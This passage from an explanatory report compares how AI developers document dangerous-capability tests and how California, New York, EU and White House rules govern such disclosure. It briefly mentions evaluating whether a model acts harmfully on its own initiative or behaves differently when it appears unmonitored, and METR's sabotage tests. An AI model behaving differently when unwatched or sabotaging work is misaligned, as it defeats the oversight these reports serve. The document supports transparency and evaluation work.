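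OpenAI had also used the easier version, which may have hidden o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but the company could have warned readers that the easier version might hide an improvement. It did clearly explain its format for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to written answers.

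### What none of the three companies disclosed

None of the reports met the other seven criteria, even partly. The researchers single out three of these criteria: an example question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a test of 33 private questions about biological weapons and the steps involved in making them, but it gave no example question. Readers therefore could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or whether a short summary counted as a correct answer. The researchers accept that publishing questions can reveal hazards or let future models train on them, but argue that one redacted example carries little risk. OpenAI had published redacted examples in a 2024 study.

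Secrecy could also explain why details about elicitation are missing, since a good method may help attackers or competitors. But OpenAI acknowledged in the o3 report that its evaluations gave only a lower bound on the model's abilities, and without those details readers can't judge how far above that bound its true abilities might be.

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the third gap, because a company would reveal nothing hazardous by writing "we would have raised the risk level if the model had outscored experts on both virology tests". Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, but neither explained what combination of results would have led to a higher risk level. None of the companies published such a rule, perhaps because it would make a bad result harder to explain away later.

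These grades probably overstate how much the industry as a whole disclosed in 2025, because the researchers chose some of the most detailed reports available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about biology and chemistry to grade. The researchers also acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

The study cannot show whether STREAM has changed anything, because it covers only reports from before the checklist existed. Grading the same companies' later reports would not settle the question either. The researchers had the impression that reports were already becoming more detailed, so later ones might have improved without STREAM.

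A better method would be to compare different parts of the same reports. STREAM covers tests of chemical and biological risks but not tests of hacking. If the chemical and biological sections improved much more than the hacking sections after August 2025, the checklist would be a more likely cause than a general trend towards longer reports. But something else, such as a regulator's interest in bioweapons, might have affected only the biology sections.

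### A database of 100,000 test results

Evaluation Cards covers far more models in much less depth. Reuel and colleagues combined published test results, benchmark descriptions and basic facts about models in one database, which has results from 30 organisations on 635 benchmarks. For each result, their software shows which settings are missing, how fully the benchmark is documented, who reported the score and whether other sources got a similar one. A reader without technical training sees a plain sentence, such as a note that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model.

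The 96.5% of results with missing basic settings usually lacked the maximum length of the model's answer (absent from 95.6%) and the temperature (absent from 93.9%). For tests of AI agents, the project also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the test, and found neither for any result.

Developers seemed to document their tests worse than outsiders did. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which a developer and an outside tester had both reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' included about 17% of them.

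Some of these gaps may come from the database rather than from the testers. The database is compiled from testing software, leaderboards and volunteers, so it may lack a setting that a developer disclosed deep in a long report. Some models, including GPT-5, also don't let users set the temperature, so a blank in that field is not always an omission.

Reuel and colleagues report that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, but this is poor evidence that designers documented their benchmarks badly. The researchers had detailed descriptions, which other software generates from papers and websites, for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with such a description scored 93% for completeness, and the rest scored 11%. Since most of the 635 benchmarks lack one, the median mostly reflects how many benchmarks the software had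 processed.

The findings on repeated tests are more useful. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. GPT-5's published scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, for instance, range from 84.7% to 98.9%.

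The widest gaps between reported scores may have simple causes. One organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models. If so, that is also a reporting failure, which giving the exact model name would have prevented.

Developers were the only source of results for 0.8% of safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% of tests of agents. This is encouraging, but the database contains only published results, so it cannot show how many safety tests companies ran but did not publish.

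Reuel and colleagues also intend to use the recommendations they collected from the literature in a later Delphi process, where experts would have to choose between items that so far have only been listed together in a review.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

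The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out what a developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every developer covered by the law must give:

- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output it supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

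Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps taken under the developer's own safety framework. They can put this in a model card or system card.

A large developer could report one test in three sentences: "Our staff tested the model on 100 virology questions without its filters. It scored 62%, and we judge the risk to be low. No outside evaluators took part." This would arguably satisfy the law for that test, but it omits the baseline, margin of error and number of attempts. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

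A checklist could still become legally binding indirectly. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, describe in it how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and comply with it. If a company wrote in its framework that it would report every biology test according to STREAM, it would be legally required to do so. But a company can avoid this duty by promising less. The law encourages developers to match or exceed best practice in their disclosures, but does not require them to.

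Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. These conditions are weaker than STREAM's for withholding sensitive details, because no independent party has to see the redacted information before publication.

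New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of this and takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened its registration portal and that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

The text of New York's law published by the State Senate requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their framework, whereas California requires only a description of their approach. The penalties also differ, with New York able to fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include missing or noncompliant documents, misleading statements and failure to follow the company's own framework. Even the larger fine is less than 1% of the annual revenue of any company it could apply to, so bad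 publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

The most important difference may be that New York's regulator can write more detailed rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The department could therefore require human baselines or confidence intervals without waiting for the legislature. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review companies' safety frameworks.

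Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from the New York bill before it passed, but other states have moved toward such audits. An Illinois law, SB 315, will add independent compliance audits from the start of 2027. California has created a public register of auditors and a framework for voluntary or required audits of AI systems' compliance with state law, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An auditor who checks only legal compliance would have to pass the three-sentence virology summary above if it was true. Audits will improve the reports only if the law requires more or auditors also assess the quality of the testing.

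### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but companies have a good reason to follow it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that complying with the Code gives a company a presumption of conformity with the matching requirements of the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate its compliance with the Act another way.

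*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes several things that companies must give the European AI Office: a detailed justification of why a model's risks are acceptable, a description of the company's security measures, and a description of how people use the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or testing other models. Companies can qualify for lighter treatment if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

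A justification is harder to write than a summary. The developer in the virology example would have to explain why a score of 62%, together with its other evidence, makes the risk acceptable, rather than just put the score beside "low risk". The explanation would probably include a comparison with a baseline or a threshold. California's law requires large developers to describe their thresholds in their general framework, but does not list such a comparison among the required contents of the report on each model.

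However, the company sends this material to a regulator, the AI Office, so readers of the public model report learn nothing new unless the company publishes the same reasoning there.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge signed on 29 September 2026, requires even less reporting. Its name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, and its six signatories are executives who lead or represent Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

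The internal teams and the auditors report to the board committee, and none of these layers involves public disclosure. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. They could use these meetings to adopt a common reporting checklist, which would make reports easier to compare. But they would be the only ones deciding what the checklist requires of their own reports. On a mixed Delphi panel, outsiders can at least vote for an item that companies dislike.

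| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What a developer must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, with a legal advantage for those who follow it | Why the risks are acceptable, how people use the model, and security measures | European AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Basic facts about the model, plus summaries of risk assessments from large developers | The public |
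| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public |
| White House accord | Voluntary, no penalties | Findings on internal controls | A committee of the company's board |

These rules are still changing. According to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026), California published recommendations for further legislation on 18 November 2026, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

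### One template for several laws

Delaney and colleagues propose a single reporting template for developers that have to satisfy California, New York and the EU. Writing three separate reports would waste effort and might produce slightly different accounts of the same risk. The template covers models that companies use internally, often before release. Anthropic, for example, was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026 but did not announce the model until 7 April. A report published at launch would have reached people worried about that internal use at least six weeks after it began.

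California and New York require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It is less clear whether the EU's rules cover internal use, but the Code of Practice defines "use" to include use by the developer.

The template covers the danger that a model does harm on its own initiative and the danger that an employee or contractor misuses, alters or steals a model. For each, the developer presents evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

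| Danger | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts harmfully by itself | Scores on tests of programming and AI research | Behaviour when it appears to be unmonitored | What the model can access and who monitors it |
| An insider misuses or steals the model | How much more the model helps than public ones do | Staff vetting and past security violations | How many people have each level of access |

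Suppose that on 3 March a company that already reports in this way gives its researchers a version of its newest model without safety filters. This version is riskier than anything the company has released, so it falls within the template's scope. The argument in the company's previous report depended on the filters being on, so it no longer holds. The template's 14-day limit gives the company until 17 March to submit a new report. If it then makes only small changes, such as adding one tool at a time, it describes their combined effect in the next quarterly report.

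The template takes its schedule from the two American laws and its requirement for a reasoned argument from the EU Code. California's law applies to models above a fixed threshold of computing power, whereas Delaney and colleagues focus on models that are riskier than those already released. They therefore advise companies to submit at least a brief report on any model above California's threshold, even if it is no riskier than a released one.

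Details about insiders go in a confidential annex for regulators, because a description of a company's access controls could help a thief. For chemical and biological risks, Delaney and colleagues tell companies to follow existing frameworks such as STREAM where possible. A voluntary checklist could shape what regulators receive even though no law mentions it.

The template goes well beyond the legal minimum, and companies are not obliged to use the additional parts. Some of its measures also need sharper definitions before anyone can compare companies. For example, one measure is the share of programming tasks in the company's own code that a model can solve, but Delaney and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to count the tasks or how much human help is too much. One company could count a corrected typo as a task while another counts only new features.

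The template also measures risk against models that are already public, so companies don't have to prove that a model poses no risk, which would be impossible. But the acceptable level of risk then rises with every slightly riskier release, the same ratchet effect that comes from comparing scores only with those of older models.

### Box-ticking

Critics often complain that people learn to satisfy checklists without telling readers anything useful. California's basic items are open to this complaint, because any developer can give its website, a contact address and a release date, regardless of how carefully it tested for safety.

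Other items can be met with either a useful answer or an empty one. A company reporting how far outside evaluators took part might write only that "external experts contributed to our assessment", or it might write that one group had the model for four working days and could not test it without safeguards. Only the second answer helps readers decide how much weight to give the outside assessment. Requiring the evaluators' names, the number of days and the type of access would leave less room for vague answers.

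Reuel and colleagues also object to the effort that checklists require. They argue that people who fill in new forms often repeat work they have already done for a model card, and that such documentation has had little uptake. Their own system fills in most fields automatically and accepts incomplete records. This saves work, but software can only collect what somebody has already written down. Automation could not have recovered the results that would have changed OpenAI's or Anthropic's conclusions, because neither company had published them.

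A fuller record can also create false confidence. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete documentation as if it were proof of good testing. For this reason, they give no letter grades or pass marks, though a company could still advertise its completeness score. The score also doesn't count some important work, such as checking whether a model had seen the test questions in training, because the system has no structured field for these checks yet.

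To discourage empty answers, Delaney and colleagues want companies to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain every omission. They cite METR, which stated in its assessment of GPT-5 that some sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model was not capable enough as an agent. Readers can dispute a reason like that, which they could not do with a blank or "not applicable". A company could still choose weak counterarguments, but outsiders who knew stronger ones could point them out.

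California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The threat of a fine should make companies more careful about what they publish, but it may also make them publish less. A company's lawyers will find it easier to defend three vague sentences than 20 pages of test results, any one of which might turn out to be wrong. Regulators could counter this by requiring specific details, as New York's can now do, and by treating omissions more harshly than honest errors that the company promptly corrects.
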